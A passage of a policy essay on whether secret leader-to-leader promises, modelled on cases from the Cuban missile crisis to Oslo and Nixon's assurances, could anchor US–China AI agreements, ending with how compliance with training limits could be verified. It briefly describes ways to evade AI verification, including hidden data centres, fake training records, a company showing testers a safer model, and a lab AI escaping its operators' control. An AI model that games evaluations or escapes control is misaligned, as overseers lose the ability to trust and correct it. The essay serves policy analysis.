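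President John F. Kennedy accepted the terms of the first letter in writing and dealt with the second privately. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador alone. Dobrynin (1962), in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, reported that Robert Kennedy offered the promise not to invade. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Robert Kennedy replied that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty if that was the only obstacle. He said that removing the missiles there would take four to five months, but that the president could say nothing about it publicly.

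Robert Kennedy said the assurance about the missiles in Turkey had to stay secret because NATO's council had formally decided to put them there, and an American announcement that they were leaving would tear the alliance apart. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, adds that the public and the allies would have seen an open trade as a concession to blackmail. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that Robert Kennedy was also to warn Dobrynin that any Soviet mention of the assurance would cancel it.

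Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw his missiles, and then sent a letter that put the Turkish part of the deal in writing. Robert Kennedy returned the letter on 30 October. Dobrynin (1962) reports in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin to the USSR Foreign Ministry* that Kennedy confirmed the understanding but refused to exchange even the most confidential letters about it, because a letter might surface years later and ruin his political career. Kennedy could offer only his word and a precedent, which was that the president had earlier kept another oral promise to Khrushchev, to withdraw some American soldiers from Thailand. Dobrynin took the letter back because he thought refusing would weaken the promise.

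In April 1963 the US Air Force dismantled the Jupiters in Turkey and Italy, slightly later than Robert Kennedy had estimated. The National Security Archive (2023) reports that Air Force leaders had their orders but knew nothing of the deal. The Turkish military was reluctant and needed special incentives to cooperate, according to Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Officials said the crisis had convinced the president that he did not want the missiles there. Bundy called this explanation accurate but incomplete.

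Some of the efforts to hide the Cuban missile deal were nastier. In December 1962 a magazine quoted an unnamed official who accused Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, of having wanted to trade American bases for Cuban ones. Letters described by Portside indicate that the official was President Kennedy, who had secretly made that trade himself.

The secret came out slowly. In his memoir, published in 1969 after his death, Robert Kennedy mentioned the conversation but denied that there had been a bargain. Khrushchev said in his memoirs, published in 1974, that there had been one. Bundy and the former secretary of state, Dean Rusk, went on denying it until a conference in Moscow in January 1989, when Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen admitted that he had edited an explicit reference to the deal out of the 1969 memoir. By then, the Americans who knew the terms had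 kept them hidden for more than 26 years. They later disagreed about how many people had known, with Sorensen counting six at the meeting that approved the message and Bundy counting nine. Dobrynin's cable appeared in English in 1994.

### Which AI promises resemble it?

The promise about Turkey required one act, removing the missiles, which was finished in about six months. The missiles stood at fixed sites, so Moscow could see whether they had gone. Kennedy gave up little, since he had already wanted them out and Khrushchev himself called them obsolete. The people who removed them did not need to know why. Once the missiles were gone, the promise had been kept, so it never had to bind Kennedy's successor, as most secret promises must.

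Few AI commitments look like this.

| Possible commitment | Is it one act? | Is it over within months? | Can the other side see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington lets a fixed batch of AI chips go to China | Yes | Yes | Yes, the chips arrive |
| A company holds back one named model for three months | Nearly | Yes | It sees that nobody has released the model, but not who uses it internally |
| Each government reports AI incidents | No | No | It sees the reports it receives, but not the incidents left out |
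| Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | No | No | Hardly |
| Neither country trains a model above a compute limit | No | Only if the limit is short | Partly |

The chip sale is the closest match to the 1962 deal, but it is a concession one side might make in return for something else and does not itself reduce AI risk. A president could approve it, call it trade policy and finish it before the next election. Most promises that would reduce the risk have to be kept every day, by people who would need to know about them. A secret trade of chips for a training limit would therefore resemble 1962 only on the American side, because on the first day Beijing would have delivered only a promise to keep to the limit.

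### From Oslo to the Interim Agreement

The official Israeli–Palestinian peace process began in 1991. Israel insisted on excluding the PLO, so the Palestinian delegates came from outside the organisation and at first sat as part of Jordan's delegation. Two years of talks produced no agreement. In secret talks near Oslo, Israel negotiated directly with the PLO. The two sides finished a Declaration of Principles in August 1993, after about eight months, and recognised each other the following month.

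The declaration was mostly a timetable. Israel would withdraw from parts of the West Bank and Gaza over a five-year interim period. The parties left the hardest issues for later: refugees, Jerusalem, Israeli settlements, borders and the status of a Palestinian state. Some negotiators hoped the easier steps would build trust for the harder ones.

Each step needed another negotiation, and the parties soon went back to secret channels. Two summits failed before the end of 1993. The Oslo negotiators, Ahmed Qurei for the PLO and Uri Savir for Israel, then resumed private work on the first Israeli withdrawal, from Gaza and Jericho. In February 1994 an Israeli settler massacred Palestinian worshippers in Hebron, and the PLO suspended all negotiations. Israeli envoys persuaded Arafat to return, secret talks resumed in Cairo, and the parties signed the Gaza–Jericho agreement on 4 May. Israel completed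 that withdrawal within three weeks.

Another back channel opened in January 1995, under cover of meetings between Arafat and Peres. For nine months the negotiators moved between cities and hotels to avoid the press and their own opponents. They had settled the main ideas of the Interim Agreement by July. Delegations of about a hundred people each then took over the details, and crowds of settlers drove them from their first hotel.

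Trouble had been building among the people left out of the secret talks. The Israeli army had no part in the Oslo talks, and according to the Palestinian negotiator Hassan Asfour, its leaders took a harder line afterwards. Some understandings from the secret talks never properly reached the large delegations. Savir admitted that relying on back channels had led to "a detachment from public opinion". Hamas carried out suicide attacks, settlers attacked Palestinians, and Rabin was assassinated five weeks after the Interim Agreement was signed.

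Even Netanyahu used a secret channel to prepare a new agreement, which he then did not carry out. Wanis-St. John concludes that back channels made agreements easier to renegotiate but no easier to implement. He draws five hypotheses from this history.

1. Back channels help rivals reach early breakthroughs.
2. Constant reliance on them brings diminishing returns, especially when the parties proceed in small steps. Existing agreements become harder to carry out and new ones harder to negotiate.
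3. Leaders who sign an agreement made this way face an "implementation dilemma". If they carry it out, they lose the trust of the groups they excluded at home. If they do not, they lose the trust of the other side.
4. Badly managed back channels recreate the conditions that led to their use. Excluded opponents grow stronger, and leaders hide the next round from them too.
5. Over time the returns turn negative, as implementation fails and conflict resumes.

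The first hypothesis has the best support, because a breakthrough came within months after two years of failure. The others are plausible, but the effects they predict are much harder to separate from everything else that was going wrong. Hamas and the settlers would also have opposed an openly negotiated withdrawal, and a hostile government could have stalled one. Wanis-St. John developed the hypotheses from this conflict and calls for testing them on others.

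Repeated secrecy could cause problems for AI diplomacy, which is likely to go step by step, from incident reports to rules about weapons and perhaps eventually to limits on training. If envoys settled every step in secret, the companies and ministries carrying out the first step would have good reason to expect a second they knew nothing about. Wanis-St. John advises leaders to use secrecy early, then rely on it less and less as they build support openly, and to carry out each agreement quickly.

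### Narrow agreements

Pruitt puts much of the blame for the Oslo deal's failure on who took part. A small group finds it easier to agree, but people who had no say have little reason to help, and the group may skip an issue that later wrecks the deal. At Oslo that issue was the settlements. Pruitt thinks the parties would have been more likely to face it if Palestinians from the West Bank had been in the room. The talks would also have taken longer, and might have failed. For the United States and China, the skipped issue could be export controls on AI chips. Two envoys could agree on safety by leaving chips aside, and the agreement could then break down at the next round of controls.

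Pruitt's remedy is to reach the final agreement in front-channel talks and to bring in a broad "central coalition" of doves, moderates and many hawks. Back channels can help build this coalition. In Northern Ireland, intermediaries spent nine years persuading armed groups and political parties that a settlement was possible, before open negotiations and a referendum. The Oslo talks took ten months by Pruitt's count. Some people in Northern Ireland still stayed out of the coalition, including a breakaway armed group, but they were too weak to restart the war.

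Pruitt makes an exception for agreements that carry themselves out, and the Jupiter trade was close to being one. A limit on AI training would need a broad coalition of companies, defence ministries and probably legislators. But that coalition could not take nine years to build, because the models the limit was meant to cover would be long out of date by then.

### The cases nobody hears about

All this evidence comes from channels that somebody eventually described. Wanis-St. John could study the Israeli–Palestinian ones because negotiators on both sides were willing to talk. An envoy whose secret trip achieved nothing has less reason to write a memoir than someone who helped to make peace, and both governments may prefer to forget the trip.

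The distortion can be large. Suppose leaders open forty secret channels and ten of them produce agreements. Historians learn of nine of the ten successes but only six of the thirty failures. They count nine successes in fifteen cases, or 60 per cent, when the true rate is 25 per cent. Historians can also underestimate the success rate, because a private understanding that works perfectly may never come to light. Until 1989, anyone who believed the American officials would have left the Jupiter trade off a list of successful secret bargains.

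Wanis-St. John compares back channels with the front channels beside them, where the conflict and the leaders are the same. In the case of Oslo, however, the participants differed, because the PLO took no part in the official Washington talks of 1991 to 1993. Oslo had both secrecy and the organisation that could commit the Palestinians, so its success cannot show how much secrecy contributed.

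## Does a private promise bind the leader who made it, or the next one?

Voters cannot punish a leader for breaking a promise they never heard of, so something else has to make the leader keep it. Unlike Kennedy's promise to remove US missiles from Turkey, most promises about AI would also have to bind the leader's successors.

### A promise without an audience

Suppose that in January an American president privately tells Xi that no American company will train a model above a certain size before the summer. In March a company asks for an exception, and the president can grant it without trouble at home. By Fearon's logic, Xi could have foreseen this and so had little reason to believe the promise. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk, because a false one is no harder to send than a true one.

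Fearon also suggests that democracies can signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states, because their leaders face a stronger audience at home. If so, a president who hides the terms of a deal gives up an American advantage. Later statistical work on military disputes found that most autocracies signal about as credibly as democracies, provided that the elite can punish the leader and foreigners can see this. Xi's audience would be senior party figures and generals, and outsiders know little about what they could do to him.

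Political scientists disagree about how large audience costs are in practice. Tomz found them in survey experiments, where every respondent reads about the broken threat. Researchers who reviewed the crises since 1945 found hardly any in which audience costs played a leading part. Leaders rarely made threats too clear to back away from, and voters cared more about the policy than about the leader's consistency. In *Promises or policies?*, Chaudoin used a survey experiment on trade to test whether leaders face audience costs for breaking international agreements. People who already had a view on free trade, for or against, reacted only mildly when a leader broke an agreement.

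The historical record is hard to interpret, though. A president who expects voters to punish a retreat will avoid threats he may not carry out, so punishments can be rare even if presidents strongly fear them. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* therefore separates the debate over whether audience costs exist from the debate over how to detect them.

If the sceptics are right, a public promise is weaker than it looks, so a private one is at less of a disadvantage, though Beijing would have no more reason to trust either.

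### Why the other side might believe it anyway

*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) argues that a private threat can work as well as a public one, even though it is less credible. In Kurizaki's model, both leaders have audiences at home. Giving way to a public threat is humiliating, but a leader can give way to a private one unnoticed, so a less credible threat may be enough. Kurizaki's example is the dispute over Alaska's boundary, in which President Theodore Roosevelt privately warned Britain that he would draw the line himself if a tribunal did not settle the matter.

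In the same way, Xi could respond to a private American warning by slowing a Chinese training project and calling it a technical delay. This explains how secrecy helps a leader give way once, but a promise of restraint has to hold for years, even if the pressure that produced it fades.

Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, examines secret reassurance between enemies. A leader with strong opponents at home who secretly reassures an enemy gives that enemy leverage, because the enemy can reveal the reassurance and the opponents can use it to damage the leader. The secret may also get out by accident, which the leader cannot control. A leader who did not mean the reassurance would be less willing to run these risks, so the enemy has some reason to believe it, even though saying the words requires no sacrifice in itself. Yarhi-Milo tests the theory on Nixon's secret assurances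 to the Chinese leadership in 1972 and on the Oslo talks.

Trump would fit this theory well. He has publicly rejected international limits on AI, so proof that he had promised Xi a limit on American training would embarrass him badly, and Xi would know it. But exposure has several weaknesses as a way to enforce the promise. Revealing the secret would probably end the deal, so Beijing would do it only when it had little left to lose. Beijing would also need evidence, and a careful president would avoid supplying any, just as Robert Kennedy refused to exchange letters about the missiles in 1962. Once the president left office, he would have much less to fear from exposure, and his successor might even welcome it.

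Trump's public position would also make him less reassuring. *Costly Concealment* (2022) presents a formal model in which states reassure each other simply by maintaining a cooperative story in public. This works because a hostile government puts itself at a disadvantage by hiding its real plans behind a friendly front. A leader who is friendly only in private cannot offer this reassurance.

Visible actions could partly make up for the weakness of a private promise. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) draws on more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63. It finds that material actions shaped policymakers' perceptions more than any diplomatic message did, though private messages were more precise than public ones. A private promise to slow down would probably carry more weight if the Chinese could also see construction stop at a large data centre.

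Leaders may choose an informal promise because it binds them less. In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson (1991) argues that states use treaties to make promises more credible, by staking their national reputation on keeping them. They choose informal deals to avoid a visible pledge and the struggle over ratification, to move quickly and quietly, and to stay free to change the terms or withdraw. Speed would matter for AI, and treaties can be slow. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took more than three years to negotiate, and SALT II, the second US–Soviet treaty on strategic arms, took seven.

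SALT II, which the Senate never ratified, shows that an informal commitment can survive a hostile successor. President Jimmy Carter signed the treaty in 1979, and Ronald Reagan won the presidency after campaigning against it. Yet in March 1981 Reagan's State Department announced that the United States would not undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. A year later Reagan still complained that it "simply legitimizes an arms race". The United States did not exceed the limits until late 1986, a year after the treaty would have expired, and it cited Soviet violations as the reason.

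Reagan had inherited a published text, however, and each side could count many of the other's weapons. A spoken understanding gives a successor much less information. Lipson notes that oral deals rarely spell out what happens in unexpected cases. American and Israeli intelligence agencies have cooperated under informal accords since a secret agreement in 1951, and even when the texts were signed, it was sometimes unclear how much spying on each other counted as cheating. Similarly, if two leaders agreed over dinner to "slow down", one government might think the promise covered only new models, while the other thought it also covered further training of old ones.

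### A worked example: tenure and detection

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two governments secretly agree to restrain their AI training. Compared with no deal, each gains 2 a year while both keep the agreement. A government that cheats gains 4 a year until the other notices.

Let p be the chance that the other side notices in any given year. The discount factor, here 0.95, is the value a government puts on a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now. Let b be the discount factor times the chance that both leaders are still in office a year later.

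Restraint is worth 2 this year, 2b next year, 2b² the year after, and so on, which adds up to 2/(1−b). A cheater gets 4 this year, and gets it again next year only if both leaders survive and the other side has noticed nothing. The total is 4/(1−b(1−p)). Restraint therefore pays when

2/(1−b) ≥ 4/(1−b(1−p)), which simplifies to b ≥ 1/(1+p).

| Yearly chance that both leaders stay | Yearly chance of detection (p) | b | b must be at least | Value of restraint | Value of cheating |
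|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.83 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.76 | 0.67 | 8.3 | 6.5 |

If both leaders are certain to stay in office, the deal holds even though a cheater has a good chance of going undetected for years. If the chance that both stay for the year is only 80 per cent, the deal fails. That figure is not very pessimistic, since it is roughly what results when each leader has an 89 per cent chance of staying. Raising the chance of detection to 50 per cent makes the deal hold again, though what could raise it for AI is a separate question.

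The result depends on several assumptions.

- The deal dies as soon as either leader leaves office.
- Detection comes at the end of a year. The other side then abandons the deal for good, and never makes a false accusation.
- The payoffs stay the same every year, and cheating brings no lasting lead.
- Neither leader fears exposure or punishment at home.

The most doubtful assumption for AI is that cheating brings no lasting lead. If a year of secret training were worth 10 instead of 4, and the chance of detection were 20 per cent, b would have to be at least 0.952. The deal would then fail even if both leaders were certain to stay in office.

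American presidents also leave on a known date, and Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. If a deal cannot survive his departure, neither government has a reason to keep it in his final year. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to keep it the year before, and so on back to the start. Real governments seldom reason this strictly, but Chinese officials planning for 2029 would still see that the known end date weakens the deal.

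It matters a good deal whether a new leader would feel bound by the old one's word. In the failing case in the table, restraint becomes worthwhile again once the chance that a successor honours the promise reaches about 39 per cent, provided the governments also count benefits that arrive after a leader has gone.

### Does the reputation belong to the leader or the country?

A successor might keep a predecessor's promise because breaking it would hurt the country's reputation. In 1906 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, worried about agreements with France that the previous government had signed. According to a document that Lipson quotes, Grey thought the agreements had led the French to expect British support in a war, and that the French would never forgive Britain for withholding it.

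Other governments may instead blame the individual leader. *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, by McGillivray and Smith, gives the example of Jordan. Jordan's Gulf neighbours cut economic ties because King Hussein would not enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered help to his son and successor, Abdullah, although Jordan's policies had barely changed.

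McGillivray and Smith model this pattern. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both sides see a breach at once, cooperation holds if the discount factor is at least (T−R)/(T−P). T is the yearly payoff from cheating, R the payoff from mutual cooperation, and P the payoff when both cheat. With the payoffs from the worked example (T = 4, R = 2, P = 0), this threshold is 0.5, which matches the result of the formula above when p is 1.

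Now suppose that foreign governments refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated but start afresh with the next one. Citizens who want the benefits of cooperation then have a reason to remove the cheat. A leader who would lose office for cheating has much more to lose, so the threshold falls to (T−R)/(T−R+V), where V is the yearly value of holding office. If V is 6, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25. This works only where citizens can easily remove a leader, which is why *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (McGillivray and Smith, 2005) concludes that easily replaced leaders can commit to deeper and more reliable cooperation.

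When the terms of a promise are secret, citizens cannot see their leader break them. Secrecy therefore removes what would make an American president trustworthy. Each new leader still gets a fresh start, so the promise is also short-lived.

*Punishing the Prince* (McGillivray and Smith, 2008) tests the argument with evidence on sovereign debt, trade, sanctions and crisis bargaining, and finds striking differences between democracies and autocracies. Several other studies have found that changes of leader matter more in more authoritarian countries, as one would expect if foreigners mostly watch whoever makes the decisions.

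Renshon, Dafoe and Huth tested that idea with two experiments in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018). In August 2014 they asked 1,804 American online workers to read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B and estimate whether A would back down. They randomly varied whether A had stood firm in earlier crises, whether its current leader had been in charge then, whether the leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy, and how strong A was compared with B.

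Respondents put country A's chance of standing firm at 80 per cent if it had stood firm before, and at 35 per cent if it had backed down. Most of this 45-point gap came from the country's record rather than the current leader's, since A's history still moved the estimate by 35 points when a different leader had been in charge during the earlier crises. Having the same leader throughout increased the effect of history by 16 points if the leader had little control, and by 24 points if the leader had complete control.

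The second experiment, in February 2015, used a detailed scenario of a crisis between the United States and Iran, based on a war game. Iran's past behaviour raised the estimate from 32 to 66 per cent. Having the same leader throughout added 5 percentage points to the effect of history if the leader had little influence and 11 if the leader had a lot. The leader's share of the effect was smaller than in the abstract case, but again grew with the leader's influence.

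The experiments suggest that a successor would inherit a good part of the country's reputation. But they concern a reputation for standing firm in a crisis, not for keeping promises. The respondents were also ordinary Americans, and Renshon and colleagues expect leaders to distinguish more sharply between a leader's reputation and the country's.

Everyone in the experiments knew what the country had done. But if a new president dropped a secret AI deal, Tokyo and London would not know unless Beijing told them and they believed it, so the president would risk far less of the country's reputation than by leaving a treaty. And since Xi and an American president both have wide control over national security, Beijing and Washington would have good reason to treat an unwritten promise as personal.

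### Nixon's letters to Thieu

In late 1972 the United States wanted to leave the Vietnam War, but President Nguyen Van Thieu of South Vietnam did not want to sign the proposed peace agreement, which let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South. Nixon wrote to Thieu privately on 14 November, promising "swift and severe retaliatory action" if North Vietnam broke the agreement. He wrote again on 5 January 1973 that the United States would "respond with full force". South Vietnam signed on 27 January.

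Nixon's promise to Thieu lost most of its value within months, while both men were still in office. In the summer of 1973 Congress passed a ban on spending for American combat in Indochina from 15 August, and Nixon, weakened by Watergate, signed it. He resigned a year later. His successor, Gerald Ford, wrote to Thieu almost at once that existing commitments remained valid. When North Vietnam launched its final offensive in 1975, Ford asked Congress for more military aid and did not get it.

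Thieu had the letters, so by Yarhi-Milo's reasoning he had leverage over Nixon. But he depended on American money and weapons, and publishing the letters would have angered the people who supplied that aid. One of his former ministers, Nguyen Tien Hung, released some of the letters in Washington on 30 April 1975, the day Saigon fell.

The order of events also worked against Thieu, who gave Nixon what he wanted in January 1973 in return for future action. Lipson notes that such agreements are fragile because one side already has its benefits when its turn comes to act. Ford apparently wanted to honour the promise, but doing so required money and bombing that only Congress could allow. In the worked example a leader either stays in office or leaves, but Nixon stayed for another year without being able to do what he had promised.

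### What Gorbachev heard in 1990

On 9 February 1990 the US secretary of state, James Baker, met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Moscow to discuss German reunification. Baker asked whether Gorbachev would prefer a united Germany outside NATO or inside it with an assurance that NATO's jurisdiction would not move one inch east. Gorbachev said that any extension of NATO's zone would be unacceptable, and Baker agreed. The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, said something similar the next day.

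Nobody turned these remarks into a written commitment covering Eastern Europe. The treaty on Germany signed in September 1990 restricted foreign troops and nuclear weapons in the former East Germany but set no such limits for countries further east. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, after Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush had left office and the Soviet Union had dissolved.

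Historians still dispute what the Americans had promised. Mark Kramer argues that the conversations concerned East German territory, and that nobody made a pledge about countries that still belonged to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Joshua Shifrinson argues that American officials led Moscow to expect a Europe in which NATO would not expand, and that informal assurances count because governments often rely on them. Mary Sarotte's account falls between these two. She argues that a limit on NATO's expansion was discussed, but that Gorbachev did not get it in writing while he had the chance. Gorbachev himself said in 2014 that NATO enlargement had not come up at the time, and in the same interview that it violated the spirit of the assurances he had received.

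The dispute would be smaller if Baker and Gorbachev had written down which territory they meant. The assurance did not stop NATO's enlargement, but Russian leaders have cited it for decades as proof that the West breaks its word. An unwritten promise can therefore fail to bind a leader's successors and still leave them with a dispute over it. The Shenzhen promise on military AI could have the same result, since Bessent alone has given three different versions of it.

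### Nixon, Meir and the Israeli bomb

Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, at the White House on 26 September 1969 and spoke with her alone about Israel's nuclear programme. No record of the conversation is public. Historians have pieced together the understanding they reached from documents written before and after the meeting, and from how both governments behaved. Israel would not test a nuclear weapon or announce that it had one, and the United States would stop pressing Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American visits to the Israeli reactor at Dimona ended.

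A year before the bargain, Rabin, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, had told American officials that a weapon nobody had tested or publicised did not count as one Israel had "introduced" to the Middle East. Under this definition, Israel could possess nuclear weapons and still keep its formal promise not to introduce them.

Meir and Nixon both left office in 1974, but the arrangement lasted for decades afterward. It survived repeated quarrels between the two governments over other matters, and a serious leak in 1986, when the Israeli technician Mordechai Vanunu gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Dimona. According to press reports, several later presidents, beginning with Bill Clinton, signed letters reassuring Israel about the arrangement.

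It lasted mainly because neither side gained from breaking it. An Israeli test or announcement would have pushed Arab governments to seek their own weapons and forced Washington to respond. An American president who exposed Israel would have had to punish a close ally or openly tolerate its bomb. In the worked example, this means cheating is worth less than 2. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the chance of detection, even if neither leader expects to survive the year. Lipson observes that a single agreement can enforce itself this way even when reputation plays no part.

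Nixon's promise to Meir was also easy for later presidents to keep because, unlike his promise to Thieu of a bombing campaign, it required no action. A new president could continue to leave Israel's nuclear program alone without asking Congress for money, and perhaps without knowing exactly what the two leaders had said in 1969.

A breach would also usually have been obvious, because an announcement is public and a nuclear explosion is hard to hide. A possible exception is the double flash that an American satellite detected over the southern oceans in September 1979. Many experts suspect it was an Israeli test, but the US government never officially said so. If they are right, the understanding survived partly because the US government preferred not to reach a conclusion.

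### Could an AI promise enforce itself?

The closest AI equivalent would be a promise not to publish models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Both governments would have their own reason to keep the promise, because terrorists could use such a model against either country. A breach would be easy to see, since publishing a model means letting anyone download it. A new leader could inherit the policy as an ordinary domestic safety rule without hearing about the conversation that produced it.

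Even this promise would be harder to keep than the Nixon–Meir understanding. Companies gain users and influence by publishing models. The two governments would have to agree on which abilities are dangerous, and the answer would change as the models improved. A government might also publish a model that it wrongly believed to be harmless.

A promise to warn the other side about incidents would be only partly self-enforcing. A government that never sent warnings could expect to stop receiving them, which gives it a reason to send some. But it could still keep quiet about its most embarrassing incidents, which might be the ones the other side most needed to hear about.

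A secret limit on training is the opposite case in almost every respect. The gain from cheating could be large and lasting, and the cheating would take place inside data centres. Keeping the limit would mean restraining companies, so each new leader would have to know about it, accept it and keep enforcing it. Such a promise would need a good chance that cheating would be detected, and successors who had some reason to feel bound by it.

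Israel kept its weapons under the 1969 understanding, and the promise the two governments honored for so long was mostly to stay silent about them. A similar bargain on AI might be just as easy to sustain. Washington and Beijing could each build a military system that the other considered dangerous, agree not to display it, and keep that promise for decades while the danger remained.

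## Can a secret AI commitment be verified?

A good chance of detecting violations can lead two governments to keep an agreement even when one of their leaders may soon leave office. Violations of an AI agreement are hard to detect because a government checking whether its rival is keeping a limit on training has to learn what happens inside data centres that also hold the rival's most valuable software. It also has to tell many people what to look for.

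### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even though doing so would free money for other uses. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to two conflicting requirements, which they call transparency and security. Transparency means that the country monitoring a deal sees enough to be likely to catch cheating. Security means that the inspected country is confident the inspectors will not learn so much that their government might do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if some amount of access satisfies both requirements.

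Their model gives the transparency requirement a precise form. Without the discounting of future benefits, cheating does not pay when

[λ + τ(1−λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret arms effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is what success is worth to the cheat compared with getting caught, k is the cost of trying, and S is the most the cheat can lose if the deal collapses. Using invented values, if λ is 10 per cent, S is 10, k is 1 and G is 50, τ must be at least 33 per cent. If G doubles to 100, τ must be at least 89 per cent. So a government that thinks a secretly trained model would give its rival a decisive lead will demand much closer inspection than one that expects a small advantage.

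For AI, the formula probably overstates the chance of detecting a violation. It counts a successful violation as detected, because it rests on the assumption that everyone learns of a new weapon at once. But a government could use a secretly trained AI model for months without telling anyone.

Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspectors could learn whether a country was complying and nothing else, rivals could always agree on enough monitoring, however tempting it was to cheat. Agreement is harder because inspectors see other things too. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office in charge of hiding the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he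 still had something to hide.

Governments can avoid this problem when they can check compliance from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and spies could easily watch the shipyards. They never managed to limit aircraft. A factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers, so a limit would have needed inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

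Data centres are more like the aircraft factories, because the same chips can be used to train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states face when they want to curb a costly military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

How much an inspector would need to see depends on the rule. To check a limit on the number of chips, the inspector only has to count them. A limit on the size of training runs requires records of the model's design, the amount of data and the computing time, which together come close to instructions for building the model. A rule about what a model can do requires access to the model itself. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, fit on a few storage devices, so an inspector who copied them would have the model,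 whereas inspectors at missile bases in the 1980s could not take a missile with them.

### What each side could check on its own

National technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and spies) are good at finding large data centres. If 100,000 AI chips draw about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. The buildings, power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide. Working out what the chips are doing is much harder than finding them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to other methods, because there is "a large leap" from finding a data centre to knowing how its owners use it.

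If the two countries promise to report AI incidents, each can compare the warnings it receives with what it already knows. An AI-driven cyberattack from abroad, for example, leaves traces in the victim's own networks. But if a system in a Chinese laboratory escaped its operators' control and they shut it down an hour later, only the laboratory's logs would show whether Beijing should have reported it. Governments can at least find out whether the other side answers a crisis line. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart on one, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls the episode in the newsletter ChinaTalk as a warning about AI hotlines.

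Promises to keep humans in charge of weapons are the hardest to check. A satellite photograph of a drone cannot show whether a person or a machine chose its target. Inspectors would have to examine command systems, which neither military is likely to allow. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a ban on producing fissile material is easier to verify than a ban on turning it into bombs, because countries produce the material slowly at a few large plants but could build the bombs quietly at many different military bases. Baker and colleagues add that small AI systems may be enough for narrow military uses, while their own verification methods are meant for activities that use thousands of chips for months. Neither satellites nor inspectors therefore seem able to verify the promise that Bessent reported from Shenzhen.

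If the two countries promise to withhold dangerous models, each will notice if the other releases one publicly. A private sale is harder to spot, and so is a company that recognises testers on its public website and shows them a safer version of its model.

If two governments agreed to limit AI training, each could probably check on its own that the other was not building data centres above a certain size, but it would need the other's help to know what was happening inside existing ones.

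### Checking a training run

Baker and colleagues break this job into four questions.

1. Did the company really do the computing it declared?
2. Did that computing follow the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres do anything else?
4. Are there data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that nobody declared?

A government that wants to cheat will do so on whichever question the inspectors are worst at answering. If inspectors would catch nine out of ten lies on the first three questions but find only three out of ten hidden data centres, they would catch a sensible cheat about 30 per cent of the time, because it would choose to hide a data centre.

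Much of the third question is arithmetic. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and normally uses 40 per cent of that capacity for useful work. In 90 days it can perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The company declares training runs and customer traffic that add up to 4.5 × 10²⁵, but power meters show that the chips were busy the whole time. The declaration leaves more than a quarter of the expected computing unexplained. The company's code may have been inefficient, or the company may have trained a model it did not declare. Baker and colleagues propose comparisons of this kind, using sensors for power, temperature and electromagnetic signals, though a small training run could fall within the margin of error.

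To answer the first question, inspectors could repeat random segments of a training run and check whether the results roughly match the records. They could use a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both countries guard. The inspecting country supplies and secures the machines, and the inspected country controls what information leaves the cluster. However, a company might invent records of a run that never happened and still pass, and researchers have yet to develop reliable tests for such fakes.

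Inspectors could also attach network taps, devices that record a random sample of the data passing between chips. Each country would suspect the other of hiding spying equipment in the taps, so they would have to agree on a simple design, watch the manufacturing and take apart some of the finished devices.

Finally, the chips could help with the checking. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software. Another, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data and see only the result, so an inspector could learn that a model had passed a safety test without seeing its weights. The UK AI Security Institute has tried such confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the group OpenMined. The technology looks much weaker against a hostile government. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features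 of leading companies' chips, and engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware after manufacture. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Baker and colleagues count six largely independent layers of verification, including whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think governments could eventually build all six, but as of July 2025 they expected that a determined cheat could get around the technical layers until research had made substantial progress.

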